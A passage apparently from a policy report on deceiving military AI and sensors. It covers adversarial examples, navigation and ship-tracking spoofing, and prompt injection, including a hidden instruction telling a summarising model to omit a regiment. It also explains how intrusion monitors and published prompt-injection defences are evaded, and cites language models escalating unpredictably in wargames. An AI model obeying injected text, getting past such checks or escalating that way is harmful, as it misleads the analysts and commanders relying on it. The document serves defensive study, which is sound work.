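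Pynnöniemi analyses a definition of information war, published by Russia in 2011, that includes forcing a state into decisions that favour the attacker. This resembles an older Soviet idea, reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information so that they choose what you want while believing the choice is their own. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a version of reflexive control for AI. The comparison is loose because reflexive control depends on knowing how an opponent reasons, so it suits attacks that plant evidence better than attacks that hide commands.

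*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares Russian and Chinese military writing on AI. The Russian writers expect whoever wins information superiority at the start of a war to gain control of the air next, and then freedom to move on the ground. Puranen and Kukkola warn that Russia's defence ministry doesn't always follow its theorists, and that the war in Ukraine has turned Russian attention back to large conventional battles. Still, Chatham House (2021) found that Russia's military AI programme favoured tools for disrupting an enemy's command and communications.

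Chinese writers want to paralyse what they call the enemy's operation system, the network that links sensors, commanders and weapons. Missiles, hacking, jamming and psychological pressure can all be used for this, and the Cyberspace Force has troops for the last three. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the psychological part, called "cognitive domain operations", began as a wartime concept aimed at an enemy's military decisions and now also covers peacetime operations against whole societies. A Chinese military concept for capturing Taipei, written in March 2025 and distributed through restricted channels, includes "collapsing cognitive cohesion" alongside cutting the city off from outside help. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) points out that this concept is not yet doctrine.

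The PLA also has a name for attacks on an enemy's AI, "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes three targets:

- Data. Troops feed the enemy's sensors junk, or use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and even engine-vibration profile of another.
- Algorithms. They look for inputs that confuse a model or send it on fruitless searches, and manoeuvre in ways that break the patterns it learned.
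- Computing power. They attack data centres and links with weapons or hacking, or flood the area with electronic noise so that the enemy's computers waste their capacity on it.

A 2021 article in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, illustrated the attack on data with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies sent twice as many reconnaissance aircraft to Calais as to Normandy and dropped twice the weight of bombs on it. A German analyst who counted flights and bombs would have wrongly concluded from accurate figures that the Allies would land at Calais. A model trained to predict an attack from reconnaissance flights could make the same mistake, and checking the data for errors would not help.

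Chinese troops practise some of this. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified the decoys as real, and Blue fired at them, which revealed its own positions. It lost more than half its fire units. The account comes from the winning commander, and nobody has published how Blue would have done without AI, so it is better evidence of what the PLA trains for than of how well the deception works.

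The PLA fears similar attacks on its own AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 Chinese articles from 2024 and 2025. The Chinese writers worry that an enemy will deceive Chinese AI with fake signals, maps and videos, or attack the power plants and computing centres it needs. They also worry about "information cocoons", in which officers stop looking at anything the software has not selected. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by the Taiwanese writer 張, urges Taiwan's navy to use polluted data and tactical decoys against Chinese planning software.

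American doctrine contains most of the same methods. A 2006 joint manual named five core capabilities for information operations: electronic warfare, hacking, psychological operations, deception and the protection of one's own plans. Its 2022 successor tells commanders to consider information when planning every operation. A 2023 RAND study quoted by The Cipher Brief found that American concepts had largely driven the Chinese military's interest in the cognitive domain.

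Published American doctrine contains less about attacking an enemy's AI than Chinese writing does, though this may only be because the United States keeps such plans secret. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2025) called for a doctrine of "AI counter measures", including polluting Chinese language models, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders and damaging computers with radio-frequency weapons.

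### How a small change misleads a model

Researchers usually describe an adversarial input, one altered so that a model misreads it, with this formula:

> Choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, y its correct label and f the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right one. The attacker looks for the change, δ, that increases the loss most without exceeding the size limit, ε, which is usually small enough that a person would not notice the change.

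An attacker with a copy of a model can calculate which way to shift each pixel of an image to increase the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The attacker changes only the image and leaves the weights alone. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy shifted each pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an image file can record. The model had classified the original as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but it classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

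Such tiny changes work because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01 and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the total rises by 10 (100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically move the total by only about 0.03. This is why ordinary camera noise seldom fools a model, even when a calculated pattern easily does.

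### From the laboratory to the field

An attacker cannot adjust each pixel in an enemy's camera, but can paint or print a pattern on an object. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so researchers look for one that raises the model's average loss over all those conditions. Anish Athalye and colleagues did this with a 3D-printed turtle in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and correctly in 2.

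Kevin Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a sign-recognition model misread it in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. James Tu and colleagues (2020) designed an object to go on a vehicle's roof. In simulated laser scans, it hid the whole vehicle from a detector about 80 per cent of the time. In a test closer to military use, Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) laid printed patterns on and around real cars and photographed the cars from above. The patterns made a detector considerably worse at finding the cars, but lighting, weather and distance made the attack harder.

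Distance leaves little room for a fine pattern, since a patch one metre square covers only about 11 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. Printers also reproduce colours imperfectly, and mud can cover the patch. An enemy's model is usually secret and may change before a pattern designed to fool it is used. Many systems also follow an object over time or compare camera images with radar data, so a pattern that works in most video frames may still fail. Ningfei Wang, Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on traffic-sign recognition against commercial cars. Some worked every time against particular functions, but most did much worse than in the original research, probably in part because the cars stored a sign in memory after recognising it once.

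Cruder tricks may suit armies better. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how US Marines tested a robot that engineers had spent six days training to detect people. Eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. They behaved in ways the model's training had not covered, and did not need a copy of the model to do so. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

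Models also fail when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force targeting model that was right about 25 per cent of the time while estimating its own accuracy at 90 per cent. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer models are surely better, but an enemy who knows their remaining weaknesses may only need to wait for conditions in which they fail, such as bad weather.

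Chinese companies sell multispectral camouflage, signature simulators and full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, according to Defense One. The sellers have published no independent tests against military AI.

### False positions and phantom ships

Jamming drowns a signal in noise, so the victim usually knows that something is wrong, while spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea reported that satellite navigation placed them at an airport some 30 kilometres inland. The research group C4ADS later found 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria between 2016 and 2018, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, five times as many as in January.

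Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, though an enemy can still jam them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of satellite-guided Excalibur shells in Ukraine had fallen from 70 per cent to 6 per cent as Russian forces adapted their electronic warfare. The Department of War thinks that China will probably put jammers in orbit, including satellite-navigation spoofers, and that China is developing other jammers for use against radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud.

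Ship-tracking messages are easy to fake because civilian ships broadcast them unencrypted and receivers generally accept them without checking that they are genuine. On the night of June 18, 2021, public tracking sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate sailing to within two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in Crimea. Live webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, then found false tracks for nearly 100 warships. Nobody has established who created them.

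A person with a webcam could show within minutes that the Sevastopol track was false. Software that watches thousands of ships and learns what is normal from the same broadcasts cannot make that check unless somebody connects it to a webcam. An enemy could also broadcast false tracks for months, until the software treats them as routine and stops raising an alarm when a real ship follows the same course.

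### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise 200 foreign documents, and one contains text telling the model to leave out a certain regiment. The model receives the analyst's instructions and the documents as one stream of text, so it may obey and produce a fluent summary that omits the regiment. This attack is called prompt injection. An enemy can carry it out without access to the military network by planting the text in a document that someone will give to the model. According to FDD, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate, because language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

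In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could have sent an email that made Copilot leak a company's files without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. No armed force has publicly reported such an attack on its own assistants. One official complained that the models on GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox, but that limit also kept attackers from reaching them by email.

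How often an injection works depends on the model, the task and how many times the attacker tries. In a 2025 competition organised by the company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3 per cent. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one in 100 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have resisted nearly every attempt. Even so, a state that can place text in thousands of documents can make many attempts.

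Tests can also make a defence look stronger than it would be against a professional hacking unit, which would adapt its attacks to that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

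### Reports planted for machines to read

Armed forces increasingly want software that reads the open internet for them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found requests in Chinese military procurement notices for systems that use open-source data to support strategic decisions. An enemy could plant reports for such systems to find. A model that searches as it answers can read an article published an hour earlier, so the planted text does not have to survive the filtering and retraining that make data poisoning less effective.

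The pro-Russian Pravda network is the best-studied case, and researchers disagree about how well it works. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, asking about each claim in three styles, for a total of 450 questions. It found that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers, rebutted them in 48 per cent and linked to Pravda articles in 12 per cent.

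Maxim Alyukov and colleagues (2025) collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 5 per cent repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning. Alyukov's team and NewsGuard tested different claims, and a third of NewsGuard's questions imitated someone who wanted propaganda, so neither team's results give a general error rate. The wording of a question affects which sources chatbots cite. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots 300 questions in 2025, they cited Russian state-linked sources in 11 per cent of answers to neutral questions and 24 per cent of answers to malicious ones.

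Alyukov's team concluded that the references mostly came from gaps in reliable coverage, and found little sign of successful manipulation. This is good news for ordinary users, but an intelligence officer has more reason to worry, because reliable reports are scarce in the first hours of a crisis in an obscure district. A planted story might be the only result, and the officer would have a strong reason to ask about it.

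### Operators who trust too much or too little

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice that they should have doubted. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile, and its operators had very little time to question the classification.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. Some then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency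 levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how often people changed their answers.

If the same holds for soldiers, many new users of military AI may be at the most trusting stage. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. The study also compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that a short course would make someone more trusting.

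Operators can also make mistakes by disregarding a system that is working correctly. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was diving towards them.

An enemy can gain by getting operators to trust a corrupted system or to distrust a sound one. Suppose operators are right 80 per cent of the time on their own and 95 per cent when they follow a sound system. Their accuracy falls to 60 per cent if they keep following a system that an enemy has corrupted to be right only that often, and to 80 per cent if the enemy persuades them to ignore a sound one. The second attack does less harm but may be far easier, since a few staged errors or a boast about a break-in could be enough. Recovering trust would be slow, because the owner has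 no quick way to prove that a model is sound.

Defense One reports that the PLA adds deceptive scenarios to its simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice. This should help against a corrupted system, but it could also make officers quicker to reject good advice unless the exercises include plenty of cases in which the software is right. CSET found that the PLA wants decision software partly to make up for weak officers. Wang and colleagues list weaknesses that the PLA itself complains about, including trouble judging a situation and making decisions independently. Officers who lack those skills are less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

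### A false track from sensor to commander

Suppose an enemy wants a coastal command to fire its few anti-ship missiles at nothing. The enemy fakes a missile boat in a bay where the chance of finding a real one on an ordinary day is 1 in 100.

1. The sensor. A hidden transmitter broadcasts ship-tracking messages in the boat's name. The command's receiver decodes them correctly, because nothing in the format is wrong. Comparing the reported position with the direction of the signal, or with radar, could expose the fake.
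2. The fusion software. This program combines reports into one picture. It receives the broadcast directly, again through a commercial tracking site, and a third time in a news item based on that site. It treats each report as ten times likelier if the boat is there than if it is not. One such report raises the probability from 1 to 9 per cent, two independent ones to 50, and three to 91. But all three come from one transmitter, so the right answer is at most 9 per cent. The software can catch the error if it records where each report originated and counts copies once.
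3. The recommendation. Another program sees a missile boat with a probability of 91 per cent and proposes a strike. A rule could forbid it to propose force until two different kinds of sensor agree, and make it show the sources behind the number.
4. The commander. The screen shows a precise figure and a deadline. The commander can ask what would be left if one source were false, or send a drone to look.

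An enemy can fool the radar check with a decoy boat and a metal reflector, though a drone's camera might still expose the decoy. Each check makes the deception more expensive but also takes time, which an enemy can exploit by inventing 50 boats. A single drone that needs 20 minutes per boat would take nearly 17 hours to check them all.

### Could a deceived system cause escalation?

An author in PLA Daily (2020) warned that AI would shorten decision time and strengthen the temptation to strike first, and that a misjudgement by automated strategic software could be devastating. It is hard to tell how interested the PLA has been in such risks since then. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read about 370 articles the newspaper published in 2023 and found warnings of unintended escalation. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation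 in literature from the following year and a half, although they quote Chinese academics who expect autonomous weapons to make American intervention more likely. Perhaps Chinese authors find it easier to discuss the danger when they can blame it on the United States.

The phantom ships of 2021 show how false tracking data might affect a military confrontation. Four days after a false track showed HMS Defender visiting Sevastopol, the real ship sailed past Crimea. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. No evidence connects the two events. But if the false track had appeared during the real voyage, Russian commanders would have had less time to check it against other evidence, such as webcam footage.

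States are reluctant to let AI control nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. But Saltini argues, in a piece published by the European Leadership Network, that nuclear commanders also rely on conventional surveillance, and that an enemy who deceives the AI used in that surveillance could make an attack appear imminent. Saltini adds that a state might strike first because it fears such interference, or consider a limited nuclear strike after its networked conventional forces collapse.

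Early-warning systems have produced false alarms without AI or enemy interference. In November 1979 a training scenario on a live computer at NORAD made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers checked the sensors directly and found nothing. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. In both cases people had enough time to question the warning, and either another source to check or a reason to distrust the machine.

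China's newer system could leave less time. The Department of War believes China is working towards launching a counterstrike before incoming missiles land. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile flies for about half an hour, so leaders would have perhaps 25 minutes to respond. Large ground radars can probably confirm the satellites' alert, and an enemy would then have to deceive two very different kinds of sensor at once.

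Direct deception of nuclear warning therefore looks much less likely than a mistaken conventional strike, which requires only a false track and a hurried commander. The remaining nuclear danger comes mostly from what such a strike could start, or from leaders who use false intelligence about the enemy's intentions to interpret an ambiguous warning. No public experiment has tested how real nuclear staffs would respond to a deceived AI system. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of invented countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases with nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and nobody was deceiving them. The result is a reason to keep language models' advice out of nuclear decisions, but it is weak evidence of how often deception would lead to war.

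## Why defensive software misses disciplined attackers

Armed forces have too many computers and documents to check by hand, so they rely on software for most of the monitoring. This software works well against common criminals, but a professional hacking unit can buy the same products, practise evading them in private, and wait for months when moving quickly would set off an alarm.

### What each tool takes for granted

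A signature is a recognisable trace of a known attack, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the address of a server that hackers have used before. Antivirus programs compare whatever reaches a computer with a long list of signatures. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it only works if somebody has already found the attack. A program that a military unit wrote for one target may never get onto the list, whereas malware that a criminal sends to a million people soon does. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the security company Mandiant's annual review of its investigations, warns against relying on signatures alone, because attackers change servers quickly and run custom malware in a device's memory.

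Anomaly detection software learns what is normal on a network and reports departures from it, such as a pay clerk's account searching engineering drawings at 3 a.m. It can therefore catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But it works only if intruders behave differently from the staff, and if none of them were present while the software was learning what was normal. An intruder who uses an administrator's account during office hours may look normal. Armed forces have a further difficulty, because in a crisis everybody works odd hours and opens unusual files, so false alarms peak when staff have the least time to check them.

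Patching can come too late. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. That average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few long-held zero-days may pull it down, so prompt patching still blocks many attacks. But Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, said the US military had put off network maintenance for three decades, according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He said defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but attackers can now use AI to chain minor ones together.

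A patch also does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. In early 2021, hackers whom the White House linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left small programs on them. These programs kept working after the owners patched the servers, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

A firewall sits between two networks and blocks traffic that breaks its rules, which are mostly about the traffic's source and type. An intruder who connects through a hacked home router in the target's city, using encrypted traffic that looks like ordinary web browsing, may not break any of them.

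An endpoint monitor is a program that records what other programs on a computer do and can stop them. It is probably the most useful of these tools against an intruder who "lives off the land" by using software already on the computer, because it records the commands people run as well as the files they open. However, it has to be running on the machine the intruder is using, and routers, firewalls and remote-login gateways usually can't run one. Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately choose these devices.

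### Ten thousand false alarms a day

As with backdoored models, even a very accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose a military network records 10 million events a day, such as logins, connections and opened files, and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It raises about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real. At ten minutes per alert, checking a day's alerts would take about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

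Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

> P(hostile | alarm) = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of events that are hostile (one in a million in this example), D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Raising D from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the share of alerts that are real. For half of them to be real, F would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

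Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to computer security. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach the lower rate and still catch most intrusions.

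Axelsson also thought that a person who mostly saw false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to check. He noted that burglars have long known that the best time to get past an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. His numbers were assumptions, and he called for measurements to replace them. But the argument holds wherever there are many harmless events and very few hostile ones, as on any big network.

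If software blocked every suspicious action without waiting for an analyst, it would interfere with about 10,000 legitimate actions a day in the first example. Stanton similarly worries that an AI agent might change network settings in a way he doesn't understand and cut off the radio of an infantryman in combat.

### What happens when detectors have to agree

A defender can do much better by waiting for two different signs of trouble. The table covers the same network, assuming both detectors have the accuracy given above, except in the last row, where each catches only 10 per cent of hostile events.

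| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two unrelated detectors agree | 9.8 | 10 | About half |
| Two detectors agree, but 20 per cent of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9.8 | 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Two unrelated detectors agree, but the intruder lives off the land | 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100 |

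The second row would make the work manageable, but truly unrelated detectors are hard to find. An engineer who repairs a server at midnight with a rarely used tool will trigger one alarm for the hour and another for the tool, and the same harmless repair causes both.

Intruders who "live off the land" use the same tools as the defender's own engineers, so each detector misses most of what the intruders do. Making the detectors more sensitive would catch more of this activity, but it would also flag more of the engineers.

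A longer operation gives the defender more chances to detect it, however. With the figures in the last row, an intruder who causes ten hostile events a day for 100 days would still set off about ten true alerts among about 1,000 false ones, and an analyst who recognises just one of the ten may uncover the whole operation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm, which lets the defender collect more evidence about a suspicious account but also gives a real intruder more time.

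Professional units reduce the risk of detection by doing less. In 2020 Russian hackers spent several months inside the network of FireEye, an American security company. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, as saying the hackers would be active for three hours one day and then stay away for a week.

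### SolarWinds

Those hackers had got in through an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. Many US government agencies ran Orion and gave it the wide access that a monitoring program needs.

Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service were inside SolarWinds' network by about January 2019. The company never established how they got in. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, or a deceptive message to an employee. The hackers spent at least nine months studying the company and using stolen passwords before they tried to change anything.

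The attackers planted a program in SolarWinds' build system, which turns source code into the finished product, and it inserted malware into Orion during the build. They didn't change Orion's source code, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong. Ken Thompson's altered compiler had much the same effect. The attackers tried the method with test code in October 2019. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds released updates that contained the malware and carried the company's genuine digital signature.

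The infected Orion updates got past most of the usual security tools. Antivirus companies had no signature for the new malware, and the customers who updated most promptly received it first. After installation, the malware waited for up to two weeks, checked for security products and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. Some firewalls did help by blocking servers from connecting to the internet, which made the malware useless because the hackers could not send it commands.

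Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an infected update. The company estimates that the hackers then broke into fewer than 100 of them. The hackers probably held back to avoid discovery. Nine federal agencies were among the victims, according to the GAO figures in Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. The Washington Times (2021) gave a slightly higher total of nine agencies and 100 companies. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, though it said government estimates agreed with its own.

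The discovery began in November 2020 with a single alert at FireEye, as its CEO told Congress (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc.*). Someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, so a busier or less careful company might have closed the alert. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered it.

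More than 100 people then worked almost around the clock on the investigation. They found that the intruders had taken tools that FireEye used to test its customers' security. They recognised the discipline of a state service, but for weeks they could not tell how the intruders had got in. After running out of other leads, they took apart the SolarWinds software on one of their servers and found the malware. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published ways to detect the malware the next day. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy also activated a kill switch in the malware that made it stop working. This did not remove the hackers from networks where they already had other ways in.

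By then almost two years had passed since the hackers first entered SolarWinds, and about nine months since the first infected update. Senator Mark Warner complained that the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort had missed the operation. More than a year later, GAO reported that agencies had kept different amounts of data, which limited the evidence. According to SC Media, the government still could not say conclusively that the hackers were gone.

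Better basic security would have helped. SecureWorld quotes testimony that most of the affected agencies lacked login codes and strict limits on users' access rights, and that these measures would have limited the hackers' success. The witness's company sold such measures, but FireEye's experience supports the point. Its login codes did not keep the hackers out, but the hackers had to register a phone to get past them, which set off the alert.

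SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. That works for ordinary programs but not for AI models, because training rarely gives the same weights twice.

### Security products as the way in

Security products are attractive targets because they have wide access and often face the internet. In September 2025, CISA ordered US agencies to check their Cisco firewalls for intruders, who were using zero-days and could keep their access through reboots and upgrades. CyberScoop reported that Cisco had been investigating attacks on several government agencies since May. Cisco blamed the state-sponsored group behind ArcaneDoor, an earlier campaign against its devices. It has not named the state, but The Record cites Wired's reporting that the earlier campaign seemed to serve China's interests.

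In April 2026 CISA disclosed that the group had another, previously unknown way of staying on the firewalls. According to Cisco (2026), this method survived an upgrade to the versions that fixed the original flaws. An owner who installed the September patches on an infected firewall could therefore have had the intruders inside it for another seven months.

Kutscher describes similar intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that hackers install on network devices. From there, they can copy passwords from passing traffic without touching a computer that has an endpoint monitor. In some cases BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the backdoor, they had no record of how the intruders had got in. Another group used a zero-day in a Dell product for recovering data after a disaster.

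The makers of security products are targets too. F5, whose equipment manages and protects traffic for many large organisations, disclosed in October 2025 that state-backed hackers had been in its development network for a long time. They had copied source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5 found no sign that the hackers had tampered with its products, but the stolen information could help them find new ways into its customers' networks.

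An armed force is still safer with firewalls, because far more attackers can exploit an open network than can find a zero-day in a Cisco device. But each extra security product is another program with flaws, and it often has more access than the programs it protects.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant publishes the median time that intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. It fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to a news summary in Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*. The 2025 figure was up from 11 days in 2024, an increase Mandiant attributes mainly to long stays on devices without standard monitoring. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. The intruders in the Air Force's Cloud One platform seem to have stayed longer, for roughly seven to ten months.

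The long fall in the overall median detection time is little evidence that defenders are finding spies sooner, because ransomware criminals announce themselves. If 40 out of 100 intrusions are ransomware attacks that come to light after five days, and 60 are espionage that defenders find after 122 days, the median is 122 days. If 60 are ransomware and 40 are espionage, the median is five days, even though defenders take just as long to find the spies. The statistics also leave out intruders whom nobody has found.

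Defenders have become better at detecting intrusions. In 2025, 52 per cent of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first evidence themselves, up from 43 per cent in 2024. By contrast, Mandia told Congress that most victims among SolarWinds' customers learned of the intrusion from the police or a business partner.

Finding intruders sooner limits what they can take. A thief copying a 2-terabyte AI model at 1 megabit a second to avoid notice would have about two-thirds of it after 122 days but only 8 per cent after 14. Discovery also sets back the hacking unit. Within days of FireEye finding the malware, the Russian service lost an operation that had taken nearly two years to build, and defenders everywhere could then search for the same traces. If fear of discovery is also why the service broke into fewer than 100 of 18,000 possible victims, detection protected thousands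 of organisations that never noticed anything.

Detecting disciplined attackers depends on having people who can follow up a strange alert, and few organisations can spare a hundred investigators. US federal agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they lacked staff, had technical trouble keeping logs and received too little information about threats.

### Why published defences for AI models fail

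Developers have also built software to protect AI models from hostile inputs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds.

| Kind of defence | How it is meant to work | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3) | Remind the model what the user asked for, or tell it to behave safely | Over 95 per cent |
| Special training (3) | Teach the model to resist examples of known attacks | 96 to 100 per cent |
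| Filters (4) | Have a second model inspect the text and block hostile inputs | Over 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | Run a secret test that shows whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | 76 to 95 per cent for one, and every time for the other |

In standard tests, some of these defences had let through only 1 or 2 per cent of attacks. Such tests usually reuse a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models. Suppose a list contains 100 attacks and a filter blocks 99. The developer reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent, but an enemy who finds the remaining attack can use it every time. Even if the filter blocks all 100, the enemy can keep changing one of them until it gets through. A low rate on a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an opponent who can experiment.

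Nasr and colleagues automated that kind of experiment with programs that proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it. They also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together beat the defences every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against a determined person.

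The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see how confident the filter was. A foreign unit attacking a model on a classified network would normally get no such feedback. But hiding a defence gave limited protection. The 76 per cent in the table came from an attack that used no knowledge of the hidden check, and the figure rose to 95 per cent once the attackers knew how it worked. A unit could also practise on the commercial version of a model that an armed force uses.

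Filters also face a base-rate problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office text, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence because they are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

### GARD and SABER

Earlier defences for image models had also shown good results at first and later failed. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance. GARD was supposed to produce defences against broad classes of attack and better ways to test them.

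The clearest results of DARPA's GARD programme are its testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a set of example defences for training researchers, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches designed to make a model detect objects that are not there. DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and planned to end the programme in fiscal year 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but budget documents from the same period still described current techniques as "brittle".

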